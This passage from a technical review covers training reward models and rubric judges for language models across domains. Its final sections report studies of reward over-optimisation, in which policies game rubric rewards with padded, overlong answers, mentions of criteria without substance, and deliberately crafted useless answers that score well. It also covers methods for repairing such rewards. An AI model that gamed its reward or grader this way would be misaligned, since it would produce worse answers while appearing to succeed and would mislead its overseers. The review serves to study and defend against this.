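The second term always pushes the old loss down. In the two-weight example, making 20% of the data medical reduces the first-step rise in medical loss from 0.0087 to 0.0064. Preventing any rise on that step would take about 75% medical data, because the model already ranks the medical pair well, which makes that pair's gradient small. The gradient grows as the medical loss rises, so replay then has more effect.

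Replay can also produce weights that suit both domains. With a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on length, the example model would correctly rank both original pairs and a medical pair that differs only in length. Training on the customer-service pair alone would not produce these weights, since nothing in that pair favours continuing to reward length.

None of these reward-model studies tested replay, so their results don't show how much old data to include. A developer would have to try several amounts and compare accuracy on held-out pairs from both domains.

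A KL penalty instead adds a cost to the training loss when the model's probabilities move away from those of its earlier version. Applied to old-domain pairs, it needs no new labels, because the earlier version supplies the target probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance a policy can lose for a given divergence on the old task. For a judge whose verdict is a single token, their result becomes:

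loss in old-domain accuracy ≤ √(KL / 2)

Here KL is the average divergence of the new judge from the old one on old-domain pairs. In the earlier example, a divergence of 0.037 limits the loss to 13.5 percentage points, and the actual loss was 10. To guarantee a loss of at most two points, the average divergence would have to be no more than 0.0008.

The limit applies to verdicts sampled from the judge's probabilities. If the system always takes the more likely verdict, a tiny change can reverse a close decision. The limit is much less useful for judges that write long explanations, because it depends on the total divergence across all tokens. With 500 tokens, the same two-point guarantee would require an average divergence per token of 0.0000016.

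CPO is designed for cases where the old data is no longer available, for instance because of patient privacy. After each task, it identifies the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. CPO reached a final accuracy of 67.32%, compared with 56.15% when the same number of randomly chosen weights were protected, so the choice of weights mattered. Luo and colleagues tested CPO only on policies that read images and text, and its value for reward models is unknown.

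## Do different domains interfere when one model or one rubric serves them all?

Training one reward model on all of a company's domains at once can avoid forgetting, but it risks negative transfer, where learning one domain makes the model worse at another. A single rubric for ten departments carries a similar risk. Sharing a model across domains can also help, because learning to spot errors in one domain may make the model better at spotting them in another.

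### When two domains want opposite things

In all 17 data sources in *JudgeProfile*, the answer that judges find more correct wins more often than it loses. The effect of verbosity varies by source. On Nectar, a set of preferences labelled by AI, the more verbose answer wins 79% of the time, but on PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmark criteria, it wins only 27% of the time. Conciseness shows the opposite pattern (34% and 78%), and the effect of formatting also changes direction. When all the sources are pooled, the more verbose answer wins 58.7% of the time, which suggests a mild general preference for long answers that neither dataset shows.

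A very simple reward model shows what this does to training. Suppose it can see only which of two answers is longer, and it gives that answer a lead of w points. Research users prefer the longer answer in 75% of pairs, and customer-service users prefer it in 25%. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of training pairs that the longer answer won. If a fraction π of the pairs come from research, the fitted weight satisfies:

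sigmoid(w) = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)

| Share of pairs from research | Fitted weight | Accuracy on research | Accuracy on customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | −1.10 | 25% | 75% |

With equal data, the two standards cancel out, so the weight is zero, every pair is a tie, and the model guesses in both domains. With an 80/20 split, the model follows the research users and gets three quarters of the customer-service pairs wrong. The negative transfer is 50 percentage points for customer service and zero for research. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not help, because the formula does not include the number of pairs.

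*JudgeProfile* took almost the same number of pairs from Nectar (2,500) and PPE Best-of-K (2,508), so a mixture of the two would be close to the equal case. The same calculation gives length a weight of about 0.12 for the mixture, compared with 1.32 for Nectar alone and −0.99 for PPE alone. In a model that also scores correctness and clarity, such a small weight would rarely change which response is preferred, so the model would lose whatever predictive value length has in each domain.

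As *JudgeProfile* points out, the reversal comes partly from how the datasets' creators built the pairs. It therefore doesn't prove that two groups of people hold opposite standards, but a reward model would still learn from it.

Telling the model the domain removes the conflict, but only if the domain changes how the model treats length. Adding a fixed bonus for customer service would do nothing, because both answers would get it. The score has to contain a product of the two:

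score = (w + v × domain) × length

Here the domain is +1 for research and −1 for customer service. Training on equal amounts of data from each gives w = 0 and v = 1.10, so the model is right 75% of the time in both domains. A language model can learn this kind of dependence if the prompt names the domain. A rubric states the dependence in words, and separate adapters store it as two sets of weights.

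### Reward models that share weights

Some of the earliest evidence on combining domains in a reward model was encouraging. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, wanted a general reward model to judge mathematics and code without collecting preference labels in those fields. They took a language model that other developers had already fine-tuned on mathematics and averaged its weights with the reward model's:

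merged weights = λ × domain model + (1 − λ) × reward model

Both models started from LLaMA-2-7B, so with λ = 0.35 the merged model has 35% of the weight change from mathematics training and 65% of the weight change from reward training. It keeps the reward model's scoring layer. The table shows accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Hard chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
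| General | 68.2 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 44.6 |
| Merged with a mathematics model | 85.2 | 84.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Merged with both | 85.2 | 83.0 | – | – |

Each domain improved performance on the other, and merging both at once lowered the code score by only about a point. Scores on hard chat and safety fell only slightly, although the general model was already below chance on both. Fine-tuning the same reward model on a small set of mathematics pairs barely raised its RewardBench mathematics score, to 68.7.

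These two domains had little potential for conflict, since a correct solution is better than an incorrect one in both. Lin and colleagues did not test unrelated domains and left medicine, finance and law for later work. A language model fine-tuned on medical text might add medical knowledge to a reward model in the same way, but it would not add a hospital's preferences about tone or length, because it was not trained on them.

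*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on preference labels from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. One of the model's outputs is a reward, trained on the source labels. The other is a critic, which learns to score source text higher than target text. DIAL trains the underlying language model to shrink that gap, so that its internal states look the same for both domains and the reward learned on the source can carry over to the target.

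Wu and Choudhury tested this on Gemma-2B and compared it with a reward model trained on the source labels alone:

| Source | Target | Source labels only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese answers | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| Formally written answers | Noisy internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 |
| 10 labelled safety examples | The full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| Short arguments | Long student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

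The first three rows show accuracy and the last shows rank correlation with the reference scores. In the translation test, DIAL did as well on average as a model trained on labels in the target language. On essays, it did much worse than a model trained on target labels, which reached a correlation of 0.855, and slightly worse than a simpler method, which reached 0.562.

Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the error in the target domain:

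target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) × distance between the domains

K is the fastest rate at which the reward can change as the text changes, and the distance measures how far apart the two collections of text are. The proof assumes that a single true reward function applies to both domains. This assumption is reasonable for an English answer and its Korean translation, but it fails when research users want long answers and customer-service users want short ones. DIAL would then do harm, because it trains the model to discard the differences between the domains, which the model needs to apply the right standard.

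A production system gave a less favourable result. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that T-Tech runs for more than 200 internal applications. They trained one reward model on general preferences and others on mixtures of general and in-house preferences, then used them to train policies. On the company's own test, the policy scored 70.73 with the general reward model and 68.58 with a mixed one, and its average answer grew from 286 tokens to 362.

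Adding labels from the target domain made the reward less useful in that domain. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that the mixed reward model learned superficial stylistic patterns from the in-house pairs. They measured the policies rather than the reward models' accuracy, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Policies trained on several domains

Most of the evidence on unlike domains sharing weights comes from policies, so it is again indirect. In many of these experiments, each domain has its own automatic check, such as a known answer or a program that verifies the format, so the same response doesn't get contradictory labels. Any harm therefore comes from learning several skills in one set of weights, which is a different problem from the conflict over length.

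*To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) compares two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five domains. The first mixes all the domains in one run of reinforcement learning. The second trains five specialists and then combines them. The best version of the second method combines them by training one model to imitate the relevant specialist on each prompt.

| Test | Before this training | Specialist in that domain | All domains mixed | Specialists combined |
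|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The mixed run matched or beat the specialists on most of these tests and took 58.3% as much computing time as the second approach. Mathematics, code and science helped each other. For example, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on the science test, higher than the science specialist.

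*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same mixture of 87,699 training examples and also found that the three reasoning domains reinforced one another. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 45.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 39.2 for the mathematics specialist. But on IFBench, which tests instruction following, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 39.8, well below the specialist's 49.0.

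That loss looks more like the result of too little training on instruction following than of a conflict between domains. Only 19% of the mixed examples were about instruction following, and the model's progress closely followed how many of them it had seen. Training on the other domains did not make up the difference. The gap also narrowed as training continued. The better result in *To Mix or To Merge* may be due to its longer mixed run or its different starting model.

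Wu and colleagues also compared how training on each domain changed the weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The similarity between mathematics and science was 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. For every pair involving instruction following or tool use, it was within about 0.002 of zero. This agrees with the gradient account of forgetting, in which updates in unrelated directions do little harm. But the smaller model's tool-use score still fell by 9.8 points after training only on instruction following, so training on one domain can harm another even when the similarity is near zero.

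Joint training did more damage at T-Tech, where the three goals had less in common. A general reward model gave one reward, programs that checked whether an answer followed instructions gave another, and the third depended on whether the model called the right software function. On an 8-billion-parameter model, training on the last two rewards together raised the instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward restored function calling, but instruction following fell to 0.687, below its starting score.

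Tsymboi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model they planned to deploy:

| Training | Company test | Instruction following | Function calling, English | Function calling, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.00 | 0.787 | 68.59 | 58.18 |
| Joint training | 70.27 | 0.770 | 70.38 | 60.88 |
| Joint training after general training, 1.7 times the budget | 70.45 | 0.786 | 72.06 | 65.29 |
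| Three specialists, merged | 69.57 | 0.799 | 72.27 | 65.96 |

Joint training made instruction following worse, while merging three specialist models improved everything. Joint training could nearly match the merged model, but it needed a larger budget and a search for the right starting point. The harm appeared only with reinforcement learning. In the earlier supervised stage, one model trained on all the data did about as well in each domain as single-domain models, and better on the company test.

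Another option is to train on one domain at a time and restrict later updates. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics. Without such restrictions, the instruction-following average rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage, but the later stages lowered it to 36.7, removing about a fifth of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy records the main directions in which each stage moved the weights. In later stages, it splits every update into three parts, multiplying the part that continues an earlier direction by 1.2 and the part that reverses one by 0.2, and leaving the rest unchanged. Adding this step raised the overall average from 48.3 to 49.5, and also improving the reward for chat brought it to 50.7. They tested three domains in one order, so it is unclear how well the method would handle ten.

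### One text for several domains

Writing a new rubric for each query means that domains don't have to share one, but model-written rubrics can make a judge less accurate. In the earlier results from *Beyond Rubrics*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.04% to 50.63% when it wrote its own rubric for each query. The model wrote each rubric without seeing the answers, so it often missed what separated them. In a sample of wrong verdicts, missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the failures, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid accounted for 24.1%.

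The alternative proposed there, Eval-Skill, writes a guide, called a skill, for each domain and leaves the judge's weights unchanged. A skill contains a workflow, such as which checks to make first and how to handle ties, followed by principles for particular situations. A stronger model drafts several workflows from the judge's results on 100 labelled cases. Eval-Skill keeps the workflows that work best on those cases, adds principles, and selects the best finished version.

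The next table compares three ways of using Qwen3-8B as a judge on RewardBench 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, wrote the rubrics and the skills.

| Category | No rubric | New rubric for each query | One skill for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.18 | 50.49 | 64.27 |
| Focus on the question | 74.35 | 77.38 | 80.51 |
| Mathematics | 59.04 | 62.65 | 71.49 |
| Precise instructions | 30.00 | 41.11 | 42.78 |
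| Safety | 69.62 | 53.43 | 93.33 |
| Average | 57.04 | 57.01 | 70.48 |

The rubrics left the average unchanged because an 11-point gain on precise instructions and smaller gains elsewhere offset a 16-point loss on safety. Unlike the rubrics, the skills came from 100 labelled cases in the same category, so some of their gain may be due to learning how the benchmark's creators labelled it.

*Beyond Rubrics* then tested each skill on other categories. The figures below are changes relative to the accuracy with no skill, so a 10% gain on a score of 50 gives 55. The columns show which category the skill came from.

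| Tested on | Chat, RewardBench | Hard chat, RewardBench | Chat, RM-Bench | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, RewardBench | −0.8% | −13.3% | −4.5% | −9.0% | −14.2% |
| Hard chat, RewardBench | −0.4% | +12.5% | +4.1% | +5.9% | +1.7% |
| Chat, RM-Bench | −7.8% | +12.3% | +11.1% | +11.1% | −5.4% |
| Factuality | −6.7% | −0.7% | +13.8% | +23.2% | −21.3% |
| Focus | −2.2% | +3.1% | −9.7% | −7.7% | +8.3% |

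Moving a skill to a different category lowered accuracy in 13 of 20 cases. The skills for factuality and for RM-Bench's chat questions each worked well on the other's category, while the skill for focus cut accuracy on factuality from 52.2% to 41.1%. *Beyond Rubrics* reports a loss every time a skill moved into or out of RewardBench's ordinary chat category, yet it lists that category among those that transfer.

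Reasoning gave the opposite result. All six transfers among three sets of mathematics and reasoning questions raised accuracy, by 10% to 32%. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, a skill from RewardBench's reasoning category did better than the skill written for them. Domains that look alike to a person can differ in what counts as a good answer, as the chat categories do, so testing a skill on held-out pairs is a better way to judge whether it will transfer than going by the domains' names.

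A rubric's specificity also affects how well it transfers between domains. The rubric that was learned from chat and helped with mathematics and code contained broad advice that applies almost anywhere. A skill that ranks one quality above another can help more in its own domain but do more harm outside it.

Covering several domains in one rubric remains difficult. *Beyond Rubrics* created a single skill for the four domains in JudgeBench. The skill helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which it sometimes made slightly worse. It usually had separate branches for different kinds of task, and the smaller models seemed unable to follow them. Length may add to the problem, since judges also become more lenient when a rule is one of many. Unless its judge is strong, a company with ten departments will probably do better with a short rubric for each department than with one rubric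 divided into ten parts.

### Choosing the rubric or adapter

Separate rubrics and separate adapters both need routing, a way to choose the right one for each query. Often the domain is already known. A support website can always load the customer-service rubric or adapter, and a developer who collects training prompts by domain can store the domain with each prompt. Routing becomes a source of error when one channel receives many kinds of queries.

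T-Tech uses a language model to classify each request by task, and the model's labels matched the human consensus in 90.6% to 99.6% of cases. The system then judges answers to classification and fact-extraction tasks against a reference answer, and open-ended writing against checklists. Agreement with human experts rose from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Routing requests by task made this possible, but the reference answers probably contributed much of the gain.

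The best way to use a checklist also varied with the task. For summaries, agreement was highest when the judge read the checklist as background and gave one verdict. For content generation, it was highest when the judge graded each item before giving an overall verdict.

Zhang and colleagues route each prompt to either a holistic assessment or a rubric with separate items. On samples from RewardBench 2, their judge was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 69.8% when it always judged holistically and 72.8% when it always used a rubric. Some of the gain may come from the judge's training on 10,000 examples scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

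If a router chooses correctly for a share q of the queries, the resulting accuracy is:

accuracy = q × accuracy with the right standard + (1 − q) × accuracy with the wrong one

Qwen3-8B scored 64.3% on factuality with the right skill, 41.1% with the skill for focus and 52.2% with no skill. A router that chose the right skill 90.6% of the time would give about 62.1%, even if every mistake led to the skill for focus. In that case, using no skill would be better only if the router were wrong on more than half of the queries.

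The average doesn't show which queries the router gets wrong. A router is most likely to fail on queries that resemble another domain, such as a question about a drug's side effects sent to a pharmacy's refund chat. If the system applies the customer-service standard, the reward will favour a short answer when the question needs a careful one. Loading the wrong adapter would cause the same error as loading the wrong rubric, so routing mistakes are not a reason to prefer either method.

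Choosing a rubric by how similar its past examples are to the new query is risky because, as *Beyond Rubrics* warns, two queries can share most of their words and still call for different priorities. A researcher and a customer may even type the same question and want different answers, in which case the router needs information about who is asking.

### Telling conflict from too little practice

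Sharing one model or rubric has helped most where domains reward the same qualities and differ mainly in subject, as mathematics, science and code do. It does most harm when a quality that makes an answer better in one domain makes it worse in another, and the model cannot identify the domain. Instruction following in the mixed policies was a milder case, because the other domains mostly failed to improve it rather than making it worse.

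A developer can check for conflicts between domains before training a shared reward model. Fitting a few attribute weights separately for each domain, as in reweighting, shows whether the weight on any important quality changes sign from one domain to another. The equivalent check for text rubrics is to test each domain's rubric on held-out pairs from the other domains.

If a shared model is doing badly in one domain, training it longer on the same mixture, with new examples, can help identify the cause. If the model has had too little training in that domain, its performance there should catch up, as it began to for instruction following. If the domains conflict over length, the problem will remain however long the training lasts, and the developer will need to tell the model which domain it is judging or give that domain its own rubric or adapter.

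## Which reward holds up when a model is trained against it?

Even a reward model that ranks 90% of test pairs correctly makes errors, and a policy trained against it can learn to exploit them. Early in training, a rising reward usually comes with better answers. Later, the policy may gain more from the reward model's errors than from real improvement, so the reward keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Accuracy on fixed test pairs is a poor predictor of over-optimisation because the policy soon writes answers unlike any in the test.

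### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about excellent answers do far more damage than mistakes about poor ones. When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(r/β)

β is the strength of the penalty, and a lower β lets the policy move further from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.2, the trained policy draws about 40% of its answers from the top-scoring tenth and 0.4% from the bottom tenth, so how the reward model ranks the worst answers relative to one another hardly matters.

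The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* lets us calculate the effect of particular errors. The table covers two faulty reward models. One reverses the order of the better half of answers, the other reverses the worse half, and each ranks the remaining answers correctly. Win rates are against the starting policy.

| β | Average reward | True win rate, better half reversed | True win rate, worse half reversed |
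|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 55.0% | 95.0% |

With the better half reversed, the reward rises with each row of the table, but the win rate peaks and then falls. Training with the worse half reversed goes almost as well as training with a perfect reward.

The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover errors such as length bias. It therefore shows where errors do the most harm, but not whether rubrics or trained reward models make fewer of them.

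Excellent answers are also hard to learn from, because the starting policy rarely writes any. A developer can take them from stronger models, but a reward model trained on them may learn those models' style. Zhang and colleagues use them to improve a rubric instead:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for the prompt.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers from 16 strong models, and the program selects the top two.
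3. GPT-4.1 looks for what separates those two and revises the rubric to reflect it.
4. The program scores the pool again and repeats the process.

In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

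Refinement raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. Even the refined rubrics failed to pick the better answer in just over half of the pairs.

### Rubrics against trained reward models

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on medical questions and used each reward to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B. HealthBench grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors.

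| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Reward model, trained on the starting policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric refined on strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The refined rubric did best, but the unrefined one had the lowest win rate, so a rubric alone was not enough. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the preference pairs and judged the win rates, so both methods had the same standard to learn.

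In other ways, the comparison favours the rubric. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria, while the reward models used Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model. They also trained on only 5,000 pairs from each source and made ten passes through them, which risks memorising the data. In longer training runs, over-optimisation began later with refined rubrics than with unrefined ones, but those runs did not include a trained reward model.

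The policy test by Xie and colleagues, cited earlier as evidence of length bias, also seems to favour rubrics. On Arena-Hard with style control, the policy trained on their rubric judge's labels had a win rate of 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for the policy trained on Skywork's labels.

The Skywork figure comes from a paper by Viswanathan and colleagues on checklist rewards, which are also written criteria. Under the same control, a policy trained with checklists fell from 54.6% to 48.4%, so it did slightly worse than the one trained with Skywork. This test is weak evidence about over-optimisation because all these policies learned through DPO from answers labelled in advance. That gives a policy less chance to find a reward's weaknesses than scoring its new answers throughout training would.

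An October 2026 study found a clear lead for a trained reward model. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on chat prompts and tested it on a newer version of Arena-Hard:

| Reward | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| Rubric, scored as a weighted sum | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.03 | 77.08 |
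| Both, combined | 81.20 | 79.58 |

The policy trained on Skywork's scores was better at its peak and stayed closer to that peak late in training. The best result came from combining the two rewards after removing the part of Skywork's score that the rubric already explained.

The amount of preference data may explain much of the disagreement with *Chasing the Tail*. Skywork's developers trained their model on 26 million preference pairs, mostly suited to general chat, while the medical reward models had at most 10,000. Xia and colleagues tested the combination only on chat because they could not easily find specialised reward models for science or medicine.

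### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Rubrics can fail badly as training rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, each with its own rubric, using the usual weighted sum of the criteria met as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed requirements rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for appropriateness, measured on separate doctor-written criteria that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

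The policy's answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in 94%.

A weighted sum allows this because easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one. Suppose a rubric gives three points for telling a parent to seek urgent care, one for explaining the urgency, one for listing warning signs, and one for each of three home care tips. An answer that omits only the instruction to seek care scores 5 out of 8, the same as an answer that omits only the tips.

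The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

reward = total weight of the groups met in full / total weight of all groups

If the first three criteria form one group and the home-care tips another, the answer without the urgent instruction drops to 3 out of 8, while the other answer stays at 5. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as one that denies credit if the answer delays urgent care.

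| Reward | Requirements met | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so its answers were still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. Having the judge read the original list and give one overall score worked equally well in medicine, but not in science. The medical result counts against explicit aggregation. Length alone does not explain the collapse, since much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate.

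Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so these scores are not clinical judgments. The study did not include a scalar reward model, so it does not show that one would have held up better.

A developer can check for this weakness before training by editing the model's answers and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

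Xia and colleagues found a similar problem in chat. They sorted rubric criteria into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each one during training. The total score rose while the conciseness score steadily fell. Most of the weight was on other dimensions, so the policy gained more by adding material than it lost by becoming wordy.

Their remedy compares a group of answers to the same prompt on each dimension separately. It rescales the scores within each dimension to the same average and spread, then weights the dimensions equally. This raised the late-training Arena-Hard average from 67.41 to 72.46, still below the 77.08 from Skywork's reward alone. Averaging the dimensions without rescaling lowered the result to 64.76.

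### Repairing a rubric during training

Supporters of rubrics can reply that a developer who spots an exploit can write a rule against it, as the SALMON researchers did when their policy began to praise its own answers. Newer methods automate this.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and add criteria as the policy changes. At each training step, their method, OnlineRubrics, does the following:

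1. The current policy and a comparison policy, such as the starting version, each write eight answers to a prompt.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric misses into new weighted criteria.
3. The model removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and these scores update the policy.

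In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks, and one that adds a useful fact about the test gets no extra credit. Comparing the two answers can expose both gaps in the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm missing criteria can do. The error in the direction of a training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. They assume that the criteria already in the rubric are correct, so adding a bad one could still make training worse.

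OnlineRubrics was tested by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and o3-mini writing the new criteria. It improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on general benchmarks and on held-out questions with human-written rubrics. The held-out rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the model could not score well there just by meeting criteria added during training.

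Adding criteria may not be enough if the scoring itself is at fault. A rule against made-up statistics, for instance, may barely lower the score of an otherwise polished answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, therefore allow changes to the criteria, the way a judge scores them and the way the scores combine. Every five training steps, their system runs this cycle:

1. A language-model agent reads recent answers and their scores and diagnoses the main weakness in the reward.
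2. It proposes several repairs, such as a new criterion, a penalty for a particular flaw or a pass-or-fail check.
3. The system scores the same recent answers with the current reward and with each proposed version.
4. It adopts the version that best fixes the problem without disturbing good scores elsewhere, or keeps the current reward if none helps.

The table gives average scores from three judges for Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play.

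| Reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each query | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

EvoRS started from the fixed general rubric and beat it by 0.7 points on writing and 5.8 on role-play. Changing only the criteria produced about a fifth of the role-play gain, so most of it depended on changes that can't be made by editing the rubric's text. The share of writing answers with known exploit patterns fell from 7.7% to 6.5% with EvoRS, but rose to 14.7% with fixed rubrics for each query.

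Using the final reward from the start worked much worse than letting the reward evolve during training. A repair seems to help most while the policy is making the mistake it targets, so a developer cannot simply copy a finished rubric from one training run to the next.

Li and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-8B policy using RewardAnything-8B as the judge. Even though this judge was trained to follow any principle, using a fixed rubric for each query lowered the policy's role-play score from 64.5 to 62.8, while EvoRS raised it to 65.7.

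Repairs also tend to leave new weaknesses. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a useless answer designed to score well on a rubric, and an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not win by a clear margin, the system adds criteria that favour it. This and other changes to how the system writes tasks and rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's score on a medical benchmark from 0.424 to 0.533. Without the deliberate attacks, the score was 0.506.

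After the first repair during training, the attacker found another exploit in 247 of 293 cases. The repairs still helped. Before training, they cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. Dai and colleagues also classified 12,147 exploits and found that a third contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Another 29% relied on loose wording, such as a rule that an answer "mentions" something.

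### Repairing the weights

Developers can repair a trained reward model by finding answers it scores wrongly and training it on the correct rankings. Traditionally, this means collecting new human preferences as the policy changes, which is slow and expensive. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automate the search with a method called REFORM:

1. They select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work found these to be especially influential.
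2. A policy trained on the same preferences writes new good answers. At each token, the method picks from the policy's likely choices in a way that pushes the reward down.
3. A policy trained on reversed preferences writes new bad answers, with the choices pushing the reward up.
4. The program keeps a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.
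5. It adds these pairs with the right ranking to the training data and retrains the reward model from scratch.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B as backbones. They altered test answers by adding padding, capitalising or repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. On average, models retrained with REFORM lost less accuracy from these changes than ordinary reward models did. Retraining also preserved accuracy on unaltered pairs and the quality of policies trained with the new rewards.

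REFORM did not use those four alterations to generate its training examples, so the correction carried over to errors nobody had described. A rubric edit is faster and easier to check, but a narrowly worded rule may miss the next version of an exploit. REFORM's weakness is that no person confirms the new labels, so retraining can teach the reward model to prefer a bad answer that was labelled good.

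Pathmanathan and Huang repaired the reward model before policy training, while OnlineRubrics and EvoRS make repairs as the policy learns. Pathmanathan and Huang's results therefore do not show whether REFORM could keep up with a policy that continually finds new exploits.

### Which comparisons use the same backbone?

| Comparison | Backbone of the judge or reward model | Same for both? |
|---|---|---|
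| Refined rubric and trained reward model, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Learned rubric and Skywork, Xie and colleagues | Not named for the rubric judge | Unknown |
| Rubric and Skywork, Xia and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Weighted sum and ProRubric, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Doubao-mini | Yes |
| Fixed rubrics and OnlineRubrics, Rezaei and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Yes |
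| Fixed rubrics and EvoRS, Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B in the main test | Yes |
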